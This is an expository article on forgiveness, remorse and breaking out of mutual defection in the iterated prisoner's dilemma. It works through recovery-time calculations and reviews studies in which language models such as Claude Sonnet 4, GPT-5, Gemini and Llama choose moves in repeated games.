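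The condition that makes guilt work resembles the rules of standing, because in both a player has nothing to make up for if the opponent is also in the wrong. But the model's reforming players defect on purpose in the opening round, even against each other, so the model doesn't describe recovery from an accident. These players also need to see whether an opponent has punished itself out of guilt, and Pereira and colleagues assume that this signal is honest.

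### Apologies and fake apologies

A player who gains from being forgiven has a reason to fake guilt. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) modelled players who could agree before a match to cooperate in every round. Proposing an agreement lowered the proposer's payoff. If a player broke the agreement, it ended and that player had to compensate the other. Players sometimes made the wrong move by accident.

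When players couldn't apologize, the most successful ones proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the match once an agreement broke down, a strategy resembling grim trigger. The population still cooperated more than it did when players couldn't make agreements.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let an offender keep the agreement in force by apologising and paying the victim a sum, γ. Apology worked best when γ was more than the cost of cooperating but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement. When γ was below the cost of cooperating, players who defected and apologised every time took over, and cooperation fell. When γ was too high, retaliating without apologising was again the better strategy. Sincere apologies were particularly useful when about one move in ten went wrong. When players could choose both how much to pay and how much to demand, players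 who demanded more than they offered always did badly.

In both models, then, the offender must give up more to make amends than it saves by not cooperating. The amends need not benefit the victim, since in the guilt model nobody receives what the offender gives up. But the apology results may not carry over to ordinary repeated games, because players there usually have no agreement to restore. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, an overview of this research, reports that apologies are uncommon between players who have made no commitments to each other.

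Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, model apology without any prior agreement. In their version of grim trigger, a player apologises after defecting by accident and forgives an opponent who apologises. Apologising lowers a player's payoff. A sincere player gets a long stretch of cooperation in return, while a faker can exploit the victim for only one round before having to apologise again, so the same loss can deter fakers without deterring sincere players. Rosenstock and O'Connor find that guilty apology is most likely to evolve when matches are long, the loss from apologising is small or moderate, and guilt is hard to fake. Always defecting also remains stable in their model, so a population will not necessarily evolve apology.

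An apology doesn't have to involve a sacrifice if players can reliably recognise guilt. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), a review of such models, concludes that an apology must involve a sacrifice, be hard to fake, or both. A written apology from a language model may require no sacrifice and be easy to fake. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), some models wrote about cooperation and repairing trust while recommending defection. The study could not establish whether they were trying to persuade the other player, had misread the payoffs, or were inconsistent.

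### What remorse can and cannot show

A high p_DC is weak evidence of contrition. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Forgiver have a p_DC of 1. Tit-for-tat cooperates after exploiting an opponent only because the opponent cooperated, regardless of who was at fault. Fear of reprisal could also produce a high p_DC. A selfish player who expects an opponent to keep retaliating until the player makes amends does better to make amends at once, as long as δ is above 1/3.

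The reason the player defected also matters. If the defection was unprovoked, cooperating next makes amends. If the player was punishing an earlier defection, cooperating next only ends the punishment, which is forgiveness in Axelrod's sense. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a strategy, confusingly named REMORSE, that always cooperates after an unprovoked defection against a cooperator but never after a justified one. Its measured p_DC could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which kind of defection was more common in the match.

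A strategy with a low p_DC, the probability of cooperating after defecting against a cooperator, can still return to cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift has a p_DC of 0 because it keeps exploiting an opponent who cooperates, but once the opponent retaliates and both defect, it cooperates in the next round.

Longer histories help to separate these explanations. Suppose a player defects without provocation and then cooperates while the victim retaliates. In the next round, a tit-for-tat player defects, while a contrite player cooperates even if it knows the round is the last. A player that only fears reprisal cooperates if enough rounds remain, but defects in a round it knows is the last. An experimenter who shows a language model only the previous round cannot use this test to distinguish contrition from tit-for-tat, because that round does not show who defected first.

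## Breaking out of mutual defection

Forgiveness and contrition can end a conflict only while one player is still cooperating. Once both are defecting, as tit-for-tat and JOSS did for most of their match, one of them has to cooperate right after a round of mutual defection to break the deadlock. The probability that a player does this is p_DD. Tit-for-tat never does, and *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, a review of the medical literature, lists the inability to reverse established mutual defection as one of the strategy's two main weaknesses.

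### Deadlock and alternating retaliation

A deadlock is a run of mutual defection that neither player leaves. Each player gets 1 point a round, 2 fewer than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. That loss is four times as large as in alternating retaliation, where the players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points each.

People often confuse alternating retaliation with mutual defection. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, refers to a "death spiral" of mutual defections between two tit-for-tat players after one of them defects by accident. If the players move simultaneously, one accident leads only to alternating retaliation, and it takes a second accident to produce a deadlock, as in the match with JOSS.

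Neither pattern has much to do with the one-shot game called Deadlock, in which both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. For example, each might get 2 points for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is best for each player and for the pair, so neither player has a reason to break out of mutual defection.

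Two tit-for-tat players who keep making mistakes will fall into both patterns. Suppose each does the opposite of what it intended in 1 per cent of rounds. If they are cooperating, one mistake makes them take turns defecting. After that, a mistake by the player who meant to defect restores mutual cooperation, while an equally likely mistake by the player who meant to cooperate leads to a deadlock of mutual defection. A mistake during the deadlock makes them take turns defecting again.

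Each of these spells lasts about 50 rounds, because either player could make the mistake that ends it. Rarer mistakes make the spells longer but barely change the share of time the players spend in each pattern. The players therefore average about 2.25 points a round if mistakes continue, however rare they are, compared with 2.5 after a single isolated mistake. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), two deterministic strategies generally end up in a repeating cycle if there are no mistakes, whereas with mistakes the long-run shares don't depend on how the match began.

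### Calculating recovery times

A strategy's recovery time, the expected number of rounds from a breakdown until both players cooperate again, follows from the probabilities p_CD, p_DC and p_DD. Researchers treat a match between two memory-one players as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), for example, the states are the four possible outcomes of a round (CC, CD, DC and DD). A round that is CD for one player is DC for the other, so *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) swaps the two middle probabilities of the second player's strategy.

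If both players use the same strategy, it doesn't matter which of them exploited the other, so CD and DC can count as a single state. Let *E* be the recovery time after one player has exploited the other, and *M* the recovery time after mutual defection.

After an exploitation, the victim cooperates with probability p_CD and the offender with probability p_DC. If both cooperate, they have recovered. If only one does, they are in another round of exploitation, and if neither does, they are in mutual defection. Therefore

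*E* = 1 + [p_CD(1 − p_DC) + (1 − p_CD)p_DC]*E* + (1 − p_CD)(1 − p_DC)*M*.

After mutual defection, each player cooperates with probability p_DD, so

*M* = 1 + 2p_DD(1 − p_DD)*E* + (1 − p_DD)²*M*.

In generous tit-for-tat, p_DC is 1, and p_CD and p_DD are both q. The first equation becomes *E* = 1 + (1 − q)*E*, so *E* = 1/q. Substituting this into the second gives *M* = (3 − 2q)/(q(2 − q)). Recovery takes longer from mutual defection than from one-sided defection because usually only one player cooperates at first, and one of them must then forgive the other's defection.

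The table shows how long recovery takes if no further mistakes occur, and the average score when each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. These figures are calculated from the standard payoffs, not taken from a published study.

| Both players use | Rounds to recover from one exploitation | Rounds to recover from mutual defection | Points a round with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 2 | 1 | 2.95 |
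| **Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3** | 3 | 4.2 | 2.97 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1** | 10 | 14.7 | 2.90 |
| **Forgiver** | never | 1 | 2.74 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | never | never | 2.25 |
| **Grim trigger (memory-one version)** | never | never | 1.04 |

"Never" means that the players need another mistake to recover. Tit-for-tat players who make mistakes in 1 per cent of rounds take about 150 rounds to recover from an exploitation and about 200 to recover from mutual defection. Contrite tit-for-tat, which needs more than one round of memory, recovers from an exploitation in 2 rounds, like win-stay lose-shift.

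Win-stay lose-shift recovers from an exploitation a round sooner on average than generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, but scores slightly less. Its players lose an average of half a point each in the round of exploitation and then 2 points each in a round of mutual defection, for a total of 2.5 points each per mistake. The generous players exploit each other for an average of three rounds and lose an average of half a point each per round, for a total of 1.5 points each.

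### Why Forgiver gets stuck after one mistake

Forgiver leaves mutual defection at once, but it doesn't recover as easily from a single exploitation. After one player defects by mistake, two Forgiver players take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, just as two tit-for-tat players do. Here is how the same mistake plays out under Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
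|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forgiver: offender** | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| **Forgiver: victim** | C | C | D | C | D |
| **Win-stay lose-shift: offender** | C | D (mistake) | D | C | C |
| **Win-stay lose-shift: victim** | C | C | D | C | C |

In round 3, the Forgiver offender goes back to cooperating while the victim retaliates. The offender has now been exploited, so it retaliates in round 4, while the victim goes back to cooperating. The two never defect in the same round, so Forgiver's tendency to cooperate after mutual defection makes no difference.

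The win-stay lose-shift player that defected by accident earned 5 points, so it defects again in round 3. The victim got 0 points and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 point, which counts as a loss, so both switch to cooperating in round 4.

Making amends can therefore slow recovery if the victim will retaliate anyway. For a strategy that never forgives an exploitation but always cooperates after mutual defection, the equations give a recovery time of (2 − *r*)/(1 − *r*) rounds after an exploitation, where *r* is the strategy's p_DC. This is 2 rounds at *r* = 0, which is win-stay lose-shift, 3 rounds at *r* = 1/2 and 11 rounds at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1, which is Forgiver, the players never recover. Remorse becomes more useful if victims sometimes forgive. As long as p_DD is 1, a higher p_DC speeds recovery when p_CD is above about 0.38 and slows it when p_CD is lower.

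In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund ran long simulations of populations in which strategies mutated and competed. Win-stay lose-shift did unexpectedly well.

### The cost of trying to cooperate

Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver play identically against a persistent defector. They alternate between cooperating, which earns 0 points, and defecting, which earns 1, so they average half a point a round. Over a hundred rounds, trying to break the deadlock every time earns about 50 points less than always defecting, while generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 earns about 33 less.

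The defector gets 5 points and 1 point in turn, which is worth more than steady cooperation whenever the game might end. A player can remove this advantage by leaving a few deadlocks unbroken. Each exploitation gains the defector 2 points compared with cooperating, and each round of mutual defection afterwards loses it 2 points. If the player breaks a deadlock with probability p_DD, the rounds of mutual defection before the next exploitation have an expected discounted number of δ/(1 − δ(1 − p_DD)). Defecting forever gains nothing if this number is at least 1, or in other words if

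p_DD ≤ 2 − 1/δ.

p_DD can be as high as about 0.89 at δ = 0.9, and as high as 1/2 at δ = 2/3. Lowering p_DD to 0.89 does little harm to win-stay lose-shift, whose recovery time after an exploitation rises from 2 rounds to about 2.5. The same change would harm two Forgiver players more. If only one of them cooperates after mutual defection, they start to alternate, and about one deadlock in five would end this way.

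The limit takes away a defector's reason to defect, but a player who breaks deadlocks still loses points to an opponent who defects regardless. Yi, Baek and Choi looked for strategies that avoid this problem in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. A strategy had to cooperate almost all the time with a copy of itself when mistakes are rare, exploit players who always cooperate, and never enter a repeating cycle in which the opponent scores more. No deterministic strategy with a memory of one round meets all three requirements. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds, four do, and only one of those also recovers when both players defect by mistake in the same round.

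The strategy TFT-ATFT plays tit-for-tat until it makes a mistake. It then does the opposite of the opponent's last move until mutual cooperation returns or the opponent has defected against it twice in a row. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* traces the recovery when both players use it. The offender defects by mistake, defects again while the victim retaliates, and then cooperates while the victim retaliates a second time. Both cooperate in the next round. Each player earns 6 points over the three rounds before cooperation resumes, instead of 9. An opponent can't exploit this sequence at will because only the player's own mistake triggers it.

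However, TFT-ATFT keeps defecting after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection. Yi and his co-authors point out that it has to, because otherwise a persistent defector could exploit it repeatedly. Two TFT-ATFT players already in a longer deadlock will therefore stay there. A strategy with a fixed, short memory can't distinguish a persistent defector from a cooperative player who is stuck, so it has to either risk repeated exploitation or stay in some deadlocks.

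A player that remembers its earlier attempts can limit its loss by trying to restore cooperation once and then giving up. Suppose it is deadlocked with an opponent who could be either a tit-for-tat player or a persistent defector, and δ is 0.9. The player cooperates for two rounds and goes back to defecting if the opponent hasn't responded. Against a persistent defector, it loses 1 point in the first round and 0.9 discounted points in the second. Against a tit-for-tat player, it loses 1 point in the first round but gains 2 points in every later round, worth 18 points in total after discounting. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is at least about 10 per cent.

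### When players take turns

The strongest published case for Forgiver is *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), which studied 26 simple strategies in a version of the game where players take turns. The strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Each was an automaton with one or two states. In each state it either cooperated or defected, and the opponent's last move determined whether it switched states. Cooperating cost a player *c* and gave the other player a benefit *b*. In the main example, *c* was 1, *b* was 3, matches lasted 100 rounds, and 5 per cent of moves were mistakes.

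Two Forgiver players averaged 174.8 points each, out of the 200 they would have earned without mistakes. Two win-stay lose-shift players averaged 106.5 and two tit-for-tat players 104.5, because neither pair could return to cooperation without another mistake.

Zagorsky and colleagues then let the 26 strategies spread or decline according to their scores, starting from 10,000 random mixtures. In 77 per cent of cases, the population settled into a stable mixture that was about 83 per cent Forgiver. Grim trigger took over in 18 per cent of cases and always defect in 5 per cent. A persistent defector earned 148.4 points against Forgiver, less than Forgiver earned against itself, so defectors couldn't invade a population of Forgiver players.

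Forgiver does so much better in this game because of the order of moves. Suppose player A defects by mistake and player B retaliates on its next turn. Players in the model don't notice their own mistakes, so A sees B's defection as unprovoked and retaliates too. But a Forgiver player that has just retaliated cooperates next whatever its opponent does, so B cooperates despite A's retaliation. A then cooperates too, and the conflict ends. When the players move simultaneously, A retaliates one round after B does, just as B goes back to cooperating. B sees this as a new exploitation and retaliates again.

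Win-stay lose-shift recovers from a mistake within two rounds if players move simultaneously, but fails to recover if they take turns. Tit-for-tat fails in both versions, but the outcome is worse when players take turns, because each player copies the defection it has just seen and a single mistake leads directly to a deadlock.

The payoffs also favoured Forgiver. In an endless match, Zagorsky and colleagues found that persistent defectors can't invade a Forgiver population if

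*b*/*c* > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε),

where ε is the probability of a mistake. At ε = 5 per cent, the benefit has to be about 2.3 times the cost. With very rare mistakes, it has to be just over twice the cost. At exactly twice the cost, a defector who exploits Forgiver every other round earns as much as a cooperator, and the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 produce the same tie. When Zagorsky and colleagues lowered *b* to 2, grim trigger took over in 52 per cent of cases, and a mixture of Forgiver, tit-for-tat and grim trigger emerged in 33 per cent. At *b* = 5, Forgiver dominated in 93 per cent.

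Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, compared the simultaneous and alternating versions of the game. If players make no mistakes, the same memory-one strategies can sustain cooperation in both. If players do make mistakes, the deterministic strategy win-stay lose-shift can still sustain cooperation in the simultaneous game, where it is evolutionarily stable as long as *b* is more than twice *c* and mistakes are rare enough. In the alternating game with mistakes, no deterministic memory-one strategy can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and players have to decide at random whether to cooperate after mutual defection.

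Park and colleagues calculate the right probability for a player that never forgives an exploitation:

p_DD = [(1 − 2ε)*b* − *c*]/[(1 − 2ε)(*b* + ε*c*)].

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and mistakes in 2 per cent of moves, this is about 0.65. Cooperative strategies in their evolutionary simulations had similar values. Forgiver's p_DD of 1 is therefore too high to be an equilibrium even when players take turns. It did well in the 2013 study partly because all 26 strategies were deterministic, so none could break deadlocks only some of the time.

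Forgiver can still do well with simultaneous moves if cooperation rarely breaks down. Pal and colleagues ran fifteen tournaments between strategies they inferred from the answers of five language models. The strategies inferred from Claude Sonnet 4, usually Forgiver, won twelve. All five models almost always opened with cooperation and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, so these tournaments seldom put Forgiver in the situation where it gets stuck.

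## Five models asked about each situation separately

Two cooperative players may never defect against each other, so their games may not reveal whether either would forgive a defection. In a preprint posted in January 2026, Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing a defection to a language model and asking for its next move. They measured forgiveness, remorse and deadlock breaking separately for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

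### How the questions worked

The prompt described an interaction between the model and another agent over several rounds, in which both would choose between L and R without knowing the other's choice. It listed the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. L meant cooperating and R meant defecting, but the prompt never used those words or named the prisoner's dilemma. It then gave both players' choices in the previous round and included an instruction to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

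Each model answered 50 times for the opening round and 50 times for each of the four possible previous outcomes. Those 250 answers give estimates of all five probabilities in a memory-one strategy, including those for situations that cooperative models might never reach in a match. Researchers can then calculate how the strategy would do against any opponent.

| Times each model cooperated, out of 50 | Opening | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited (p_CD) | After exploiting (p_DC) | After mutual defection (p_DD) | Closest standard strategy |
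|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, loosely |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger (memory-one version) |
| **GPT-5** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Only Llama ever forgave in the narrow sense. After exploiting the other player, Claude and Llama almost always cooperated, GPT-5 did so about half the time, and Gemini and GPT-4o almost never did. Claude and GPT-5 always tried to break a deadlock, and GPT-4o never did.

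The strategy names are approximate. Gemini's 42 per cent cooperation rate after mutual defection is almost midway between that of grim trigger, which would never cooperate there, and that of win-stay lose-shift, which always would. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues classed a Gemini strategy with the same 42 per cent rate as close to grim trigger.

The percentages also need some care because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero for every model except GPT-5. At temperature zero, a model should always give its most probable answer. Llama's split of 28 to 22 therefore suggests that the two letters were almost equally probable and that tiny numerical differences between runs determined which one it gave. Fifty identical answers could likewise reflect a strong or a slight preference, and a slight one would produce mixed answers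 at the higher temperatures that people often use.

L always stood for cooperation, so a model biased toward the letter L would look cooperative. A test in which the prompt described a single round with no further interaction mostly rules out this bias. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never chose L in 50 answers, and Gemini chose it 8 times. Llama chose it all 50 times, although defecting earns more whatever the other player does. A bias toward L could explain part of Llama's cooperation, but not all of it, since Llama usually chose R after being exploited.

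### How quickly each strategy recovers

The recovery times below come from applying the Markov-chain method to the paper's counts, since the paper doesn't report any. This assumes that each frequency is a probability that applies independently in every round, and that both players use the same model's strategy.

| Both players use the strategy of | Rounds to recover from one exploitation | Rounds to recover from mutual defection | Points a round with 1% mistakes |
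|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 3.2 | 1 | 2.94 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.96 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 9.5 | 8.5 | 2.78 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | never | 1 | 2.74 |
| **GPT-4o** | never | never | 1.04 |

GPT-4o and Claude fail to recover for opposite reasons. Two GPT-4o players go straight into mutual defection and stay there, while two Claude players take turns exploiting each other, as any two Forgiver players do after one mistake.

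GPT-5 avoids Claude's problem because it is less consistent. As the victim it also always retaliates, but as the offender it defects again 46 per cent of the time. When that happens, both players defect in the same round and then cooperate in the next. With a p_DC of 0.54 and a p_DD of 1, the recovery time is 1.46/0.46, or about 3.2 rounds.

Llama's strategy takes slightly longer to recover than GPT-5's but loses fewer points on the way, as generous tit-for-tat does compared with win-stay lose-shift.

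These recovery times are fairly uncertain because each model gave only 50 answers per situation. Varying the rate that matters most for each model across its 95 per cent confidence interval gives 2.7 to 4 rounds for GPT-5, 2.6 to 6.3 for Llama, and about 6 to 18 for Gemini. Claude's "never" depends on a p_DC of exactly 1. Claude cooperated in all 50 answers, but that is consistent with a true rate as low as 93 per cent, at which two Claude players would recover in about 15 rounds.

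### Partners and rivals

Pal and colleagues also classified the strategies by how they treat an opponent. A *partner* fully cooperates with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. A *rival*, such as always defect, never scores less than any opponent it plays. Tit-for-tat is a partner if players are patient enough, but in a game that might end it isn't quite a rival, because an opponent who defects in the last round scores more.

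If the game never ends, all five strategies are partners, and GPT-4o's is also a rival. An opponent can exploit GPT-4o's strategy once, but one round makes no difference to an average over infinitely many rounds.

At a stopping probability of 0.01, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria. Claude's and GPT-5's fail because a persistent defector can exploit them every other round, though this earns the defector an average of only about 3.01 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating. Pal and colleagues tried a million random memory-one opponents against each strategy. Only about 2 per cent scored more against Claude's strategy than it scores against itself, and less than 1 per cent did so against GPT-5's.

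Gemini's strategy fails because it sometimes defects in the first round. It averages 2.96 points a round against itself, whereas Claude's strategy averages 2.98 against Gemini's because it always cooperates in the first round.

Llama's strategy forgives 26 per cent of the time. To deter an occasional defector, a strategy can forgive at most 1 − 2/(3δ) of the time. This limit is about 33 per cent when the stopping probability is 0.01, so Llama's strategy remains a partner. At a stopping probability of 0.2, the limit falls to about 17 per cent and Llama's strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

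### Showing the models two rounds

In the baseline, a model that has just exploited the other player isn't shown whether it was retaliating or had defected without provocation. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds. This gave 21 situations, including the opening and the four possible outcomes of round one, and they again asked for 50 answers in each. Here are five of the situations.

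| Times each model cooperated, out of 50 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The other defected after mutual cooperation** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| **The model exploited the other, then the other exploited it** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| **The model defected after mutual cooperation** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| **The other exploited the model, then the model exploited it** | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
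| **Two rounds of mutual defection** | 50 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 50 |

GPT-5's answers come closest to guilt-based retaliation. It always retaliated when the other player broke off mutual cooperation, but it cooperated 46 times out of 50 when the other player had apparently been retaliating for GPT-5's own defection. A contrite tit-for-tat player would do the same, while a tit-for-tat player would defect in both cases. GPT-5 made amends less reliably, cooperating only 32 times out of 50 after breaking off mutual cooperation itself. It may also have accepted punishment only to get back to 3 points a round, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no known last round.

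Llama accepted punishment too, but it also cooperated after most unprovoked defections, so its answers look more like general leniency. It never cooperated after the other player had exploited it twice in a row, which resembles tit-for-two-tats.

Claude's behavior looked like remorse in the baseline, but not when it was shown an extra round. In the baseline, it cooperated every time after exploiting the other player. With two rounds shown, it cooperated every time if it had been retaliating, but never if it had broken off mutual cooperation itself. A contrite player would cooperate in both cases, and the second is where it would owe amends. The exception was an unprovoked defection in the opening round, after which Claude cooperated in round two all 50 times.

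Gemini also cooperated after mutual defection only when the defection had just begun. It did so 29 times out of 50 if both players had cooperated in the round before, and never if either had defected in that round. Since a real deadlock lasts more than one round, Gemini never cooperated in one.

These answers change the recovery times considerably. With the two-round counts, two Llama players recover from one exploitation in about 1.2 rounds instead of 3.9, and two GPT-5 players in about 5.7 instead of 3.2. Two Gemini players, who took 9.5 rounds before, now never recover. Pairs of Claude or GPT-4o players still don't recover. After one mistaken defection, two Claude players now alternate between mutual defection and a round in which one exploits the other, with the exploiter changing each time. They average 1.75 points each per round, compared with 2.5 for the simple alternation in the one-round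 version.

However, quick recovery makes Llama's strategy exploitable. Llama forgives 76 per cent of first defections, far above the limit of a third, so an opponent gains by defecting occasionally. Pal and colleagues found that the two-round strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are partners in a game that almost never ends, while those of Gemini and Llama aren't equilibria at all.

### Matches of ten rounds

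Pal and colleagues also had the models play real matches, in which each prompt listed every earlier round. Each model played one match against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of fifteen matches. When the prompt said the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round.

They then repeated the fifteen matches with a prompt that gave the length as exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every match it played. No other model defected. Against another model, GPT-5 finished with 32 points to the opponent's 27, but two copies of GPT-5 got only 28 each because both defected in the last round.

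Claude and GPT-4o always defected when the question described a one-shot game, but not in the tenth round, where defecting is the better choice for the same reason. Backward induction would also require defecting earlier in anticipation of the end, but none of the models did this.

In the thirty matches, nobody defected early enough for anyone to respond, so the matches provide no information about forgiveness, remorse or deadlock breaking.

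### Tournaments between the inferred strategies

Pal and colleagues ran fifteen tournaments using the one-round strategies from the baseline and from fourteen variations in the prompt, the payoffs or the stopping probability. They report that Claude's strategies won twelve tournaments when each strategy also played a copy of itself. In the main text, they report eleven wins for Claude without those matches. They add that Claude was always in the top three, and conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

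The payoff tables in the paper's supplement don't support these figures. When each strategy's score against its own copy is included, Claude comes first in only seven tournaments, two of them ties. It finishes outside the top three in four tournaments and last in two of those. Subtracting the scores against copies still leaves Claude first in seven, but Gemini then also comes first in seven, counting one tie between all five models. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A check of one match from the tournament where cooperation cost the most, using the strategies listed there, agrees with the supplement, so its tables are probably more reliable.

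Whichever count is right, first place often means very little. In the baseline tournament, GPT-5 scored 14.9793 and Claude scored 14.9792, where five fully cooperative matches would give 15 points. Both players always cooperated in matches without Gemini, so the ranking depended almost entirely on how well each strategy did when Gemini opened with a defection. In one of the other tournaments, all five models always opened with cooperation and tied.

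Claude did worst when opponents often defected at the start. In the tournament where cooperating meant giving up the most points, each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and 9 for mutual defection. Gemini cooperated in the first round only 5 times out of 50, and Claude kept returning to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. Gemini averaged 13.6 points a round in their match and Claude averaged 5.0.

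None of these tournaments included mistakes, so two Forgiver players never got stuck. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, Claude's baseline strategy averages 2.74 points against itself instead of 3, behind the strategies of Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini. A tournament with mistakes could easily have a different winner.

### Whether isolated answers predict play

Giving a one-letter answer about a single described round differs greatly from playing a match. The model has no real opponent, can't explain its choice, and may have to continue from a move it would never have made. In practice, a model would usually see more of the history and often write out its reasoning first.

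The best evidence for this objection comes from the study itself. Adding one more round of history reversed Claude's response to its own unprovoked defection and stopped Gemini from trying to leave a deadlock. Even small changes in wording seem to matter. In round two of the longer experiment, the models knew the outcome of one round, as in the baseline, but the prompt called that round the first. Gemini's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 21 to 4 out of 50, while Llama's rose from 28 to 50.

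Other research suggests that behavior may change further in longer games. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperative intent declined as models could recall more of the past. Its models were prompted to reason in up to 500 words before choosing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows models the last ten rounds and estimates, after each sentence of their reasoning, how likely they are to defect. A one-letter answer doesn't show this process. This limitation matters less for GPT-5, which ran at high reasoning effort and so could work through the problem before giving its letter. However, some of the differences between GPT-5 and the other models may come from the amount of reasoning.

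A match also requires a model to judge what kind of opponent it faces. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes mismatches between what models observe, what they believe about an opponent and what they then do. A model could therefore give sensible answers about isolated rounds and still play badly against an opponent whose strategy it has to work out.

In matches, unlike in separate questions, researchers can only measure responses to situations that occur, as the ten-round games show. Pal and colleagues also point out that the cooperation rates in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* come from models that could see the whole match so far. A model's cooperation rate after being exploited therefore averages over many different histories, so it may differ from the model's answer to a question about one round.

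Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose not to cooperate right after being exploited in all 50 answers under each of three conditions: the baseline, exploitation in the opening round, and exploitation after mutual cooperation. Their answers after exploiting the other player or after mutual defection were less stable. Even GPT-4o, which never cooperated after mutual defection in the baseline, did so 47 times out of 50 when cooperating lowered its payoff only slightly.

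## Forgiveness and retaliation in actual matches

To see how a model responds to defection during a match, researchers usually pair it with programs that defect, since cooperative models may never defect against each other.

### GPT-4 and the opponent that defected once

The best-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that. The prompt gave the payoffs and the number of rounds, and called the two options F and J. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0.

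Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as particularly unforgiving, but only one of its nine defections, in round two, came right after it was exploited. The other eight came after GPT-4 had exploited a player who had gone back to cooperating, so they show a lack of remorse (a low p_DC). GPT-4 was unforgiving in Axelrod's sense, but the match tested p_CD only once.

GPT-4 also scored more by defecting, with 90 points instead of the 72 it would have scored by returning to cooperation in round two. The program scored 10 points instead of 82. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection can be the equilibrium when both players know the number of rounds. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

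GPT-4 never defected against a program that always cooperated, even though defecting in every round would have raised its score from 80 to 100. Self-interest therefore doesn't fully explain its choices. It started defecting after a single defection by an opponent, as grim trigger would.

The journal version of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) includes four other models, two of which are the older OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

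| Rounds in which the model defected, out of 10 | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects once, then cooperates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **Claude 2** | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **text-davinci-003** | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| **text-davinci-002** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4's row looks like retaliation. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round even with an opponent that always defected, so their results in the middle column are weak evidence of forgiveness. Claude 2 defected about equally often whatever the opponent did. The model text-davinci-003 defected nine times against an opponent that always cooperated and only once against the program that had defected first, which is hard to explain as a response to betrayal.

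Akata and colleagues also varied the labels, the order of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the match. GPT-4 still rarely went back to cooperating, except in two versions that gave the payoffs in coins. It cooperated again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. Its behaviour didn't change in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, so it probably wasn't working out the equilibrium.

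### Random opponents

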